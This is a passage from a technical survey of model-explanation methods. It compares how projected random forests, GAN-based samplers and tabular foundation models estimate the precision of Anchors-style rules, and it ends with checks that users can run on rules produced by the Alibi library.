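Amoukou and Brunel estimate the same-decision probability without a model of the columns. They train a random forest to predict the model's output, or reuse the model if it is already a forest. To predict from only the rule's features, they "project" the forest onto those features by sending the case down both branches whenever a tree tests any other feature.

Suppose a tree imitates the model that requires both A and B. It tests B first, and A only if B is true. For the rule "A", the case goes down both branches at the test on B. One branch ends in a leaf with the 500 training rows where B is false. The other continues to the test on A and ends in a leaf with the 485 rows where both are true. Averaging over all 985 rows would give 0.49, which is wrong because most rows in the first leaf do not have A.

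The algorithm avoids this by also sending the training rows down both branches at every test on B. It keeps only the rows that reach every leaf the case reaches, which are the 500 rows with A. The model predicts "yes" for 485 of them, so the estimate is 0.97. The forest averages such estimates over its trees.

This method also scores the rule on real matching rows, but it matches them more loosely. A row matches if it falls on the same side as the case being explained in the forest's tests on the rule features, even if its exact values differ. The method never runs the model on a made-up row, so the model's behaviour on impossible inputs cannot affect the result.

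Amoukou and Brunel prove that the estimate converges to the true conditional distribution as the table grows, under three assumptions:

- The outcome has a continuous distribution for every combination of feature values.
- Within each leaf, the outcome's distribution becomes nearly constant as the table grows.
- The number of rows per leaf grows fast enough, and the number of trees grows no faster than some power of the number of rows in the table.

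A classifier's label takes only a few values, which violates the first assumption, so the theorem does not cover labels. The method may still converge for them, since classification requires only a single probability, not a whole distribution.

The theorem also gives no error bound for a table of a given size. In a simulation with 10,000 rows, the authors compared the estimated and true probabilities that the outcome lies below a given value. The largest gap averaged about 0.01 with two features fixed and 0.26 with four. The average error over all outcome values was small in both cases, so the large gaps must be confined to a narrow range of outcomes. An error of that size would still matter for a threshold of 0.95 if the outcome value of interest fell in that range. The authors leave estimates of uncertainty to future work.

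To build a Sufficient Rule, the method picks a smallest subset of its ten preselected columns that reaches the required probability. It then merges neighbouring cells of the projected forest into the largest range of values over which the probability stays high enough.

When several features carry the same information, a prediction can have several equally valid explanations. In a simulated table about lung cancer with 12 yes-or-no columns, one person's prediction had five, including "smoking and coughing" (0.93), "smoking and fatigue" (0.90) and "coughing and allergy" (0.92). Another of the five combined coughing with yellow fingers and an attention disorder. Yellow fingers probably stand in for smoking here, an example of the weakness of conditional methods described earlier. Amoukou and Brunel summarise such lists by the share of explanations that contain each feature, which is 80% for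 coughing.

### A generator inside the Anchors search

Each of these methods changes the search or the type of rule along with the sampler. *GANchors* (David, Keane and Noh, 2019) keeps the Anchors search and replaces only the sampler, so it is the best test of whether the sampler is the cause. Its experiment uses images, where the original Anchors sampler overlays two pictures.

Their replacement uses a generative adversarial network, whose generator turns a list of random numbers into a realistic image. To test an anchor, the software:

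1. starts from random numbers and generates an image
2. adjusts the numbers step by step until the image closely matches the kept segments
3. pastes the original segments onto the result and asks the classifier for a label.

In a faster version, another network provides good starting numbers. The experiment used one handwritten image of each digit, divided into 15 segments, and ran each explanation method three times.

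| Sampler | Segments in the anchor | Reported precision | Minutes per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original overlay | 4.2 | 0.982 | 0.08 |
| Generator | 1.87 | 0.987 | 4.46 |
| Generator with suggested starts | 1.63 | 0.993 | 1.62 |

The anchors were less than half as long with the generator, as one would expect if recombination makes rules too long. A few strokes of a handwritten 2 largely determine the rest of the digit, so an anchor that keeps those strokes needs few others.

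However, this evidence comes from only ten images. Each method measured precision on images it had generated itself, so the precision figures are not comparable. Nobody checked the shorter anchors on real images with similar segments. The generator also doesn't sample from the true conditional distribution. Its images match the kept segments, but nothing ensures that each kind of image appears as often as it should. If the images vary too little, a short anchor will look more reliable than it is. With photographs of faces, David and colleagues found that a stricter match gave less varied images.

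They also warn that a segment in their anchors may only be correlated with the pixels that the classifier uses.

### Samplers for tables

David and colleagues suggested using generators for tables too, but no published experiment seems to have put one inside the Anchors search while leaving everything else unchanged. The causal evidence is therefore weaker for tables than for images, even though the mathematics is clearer for tables.

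*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of variants of the related method LIME, lists several whose samplers imitate the data distribution. SEGAL uses a generative model, and GMM-LIME uses a mixture of Gaussian distributions. But LIME fits feature weights and has no rule to hold fixed while sampling, so any improvement to LIME doesn't carry over directly to Anchors.

Tabular foundation models may offer a way to avoid generating rows. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies the pretrained network TabPFN to Shapley values. In the paper's direct approach, TabPFN receives the whole table and predicts the output from a chosen set of features, treating the others as missing. The paper does not apply this to Anchors, but the same step could estimate a rule's precision if the column to predict recorded whether the model being explained gives each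 row the same label as x. Rules with numeric ranges would need an extra step, such as averaging the predictions over real rows within the range.

Recent work on Anchors itself has focused on speed. Yu and colleagues chose settings that, on average, change coverage by less than 10% and rule length by less than 25% from the original method. If the original rules are too long because of the sampler, a faster method designed to reproduce them will have the same fault.

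A clean test on a large table would not require a generator. In Adult, a rule with 1% coverage matches about 300 of 30,000 training rows. One could run Alibi twice with the same bins, beam width and threshold, using its usual sampler in the first run and whole matching rows in the second, and compare the length and held-out precision of the rules. The second run would have to count distinct rows and reject rules with too few matches. The first run should reject the same rules, to separate the effect of that limit from the effect of the correlations.

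### What a second model can get wrong

A generator replaces the error from recombination with its own modeling error. If 40% of the diagnosed patients it generates are treated, instead of the correct 80%, the rule "diagnosed" will have an estimated precision of 0.60 instead of 0.20. As with recombination, drawing more samples makes this estimate more stable but not more accurate.

Such errors are easy to miss because the usual measures of fit average over the whole table. Leaving out the link between diagnosis and treatment would worsen a model's fit by only 0.07 nats per patient on average, the mutual information calculated earlier. A training procedure that penalises complexity might well drop the link, even though whether the rule is right for most diagnosed patients depends on it.

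Rare rules remain the hardest because a generator can produce a million diagnosed patients after learning about them from only 20 real ones. It can improve on those 20 rows only if its assumptions about similar patients are correct. Recombination also relies on an assumption, that the remaining features are independent of the rule, but a fitted model can at least replace it with one closer to the data.

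The extra time depends on the method. The faster generator in the digit experiment took about 20 times as long as the original sampler, not counting the time to train it. For a table, one can generate complete rows in advance and keep those that meet each rule. At a coverage of 1.1%, 5,400 generated rows would supply about 59 matches, though these would not count as new observations of real people.

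### A check for users

Users can test a rule from the existing software without building a better sampler. They can measure its precision on held-out rows, as in the studies of real tables, and compare it with the reported precision. They can also draw recombined rows for the same rule and look for combinations of values that cannot occur.

Exposing a bad rule takes far fewer rows than certifying a good one. If a rule's true precision were 0.95, three or more disagreements among ten matching rows would occur only about 1% of the time. But ten agreements out of ten would not be enough to certify the rule. Someone who checks hundreds of rules should expect a few false alarms and test the suspicious rules on more rows.

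Alibi makes the recombined rows easy to inspect. In Seldon's code, the sampler stores up to ten rows that the model classified the same way as the original row and up to ten that it classified differently. Its "perturbation" method can draw more. The rows classified differently are the most useful for finding out why a rule is too long. If someone removes the condition "male" from a rule about husbands, and most of the new rows classified differently are women listed as husbands, the sampler is probably why the rule included that condition.

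A rule can fail even when all its recombined rows look plausible, as in the hospital example. It therefore also helps to compare the columns outside the rule in those rows with the same columns in the real rows that satisfy the rule.
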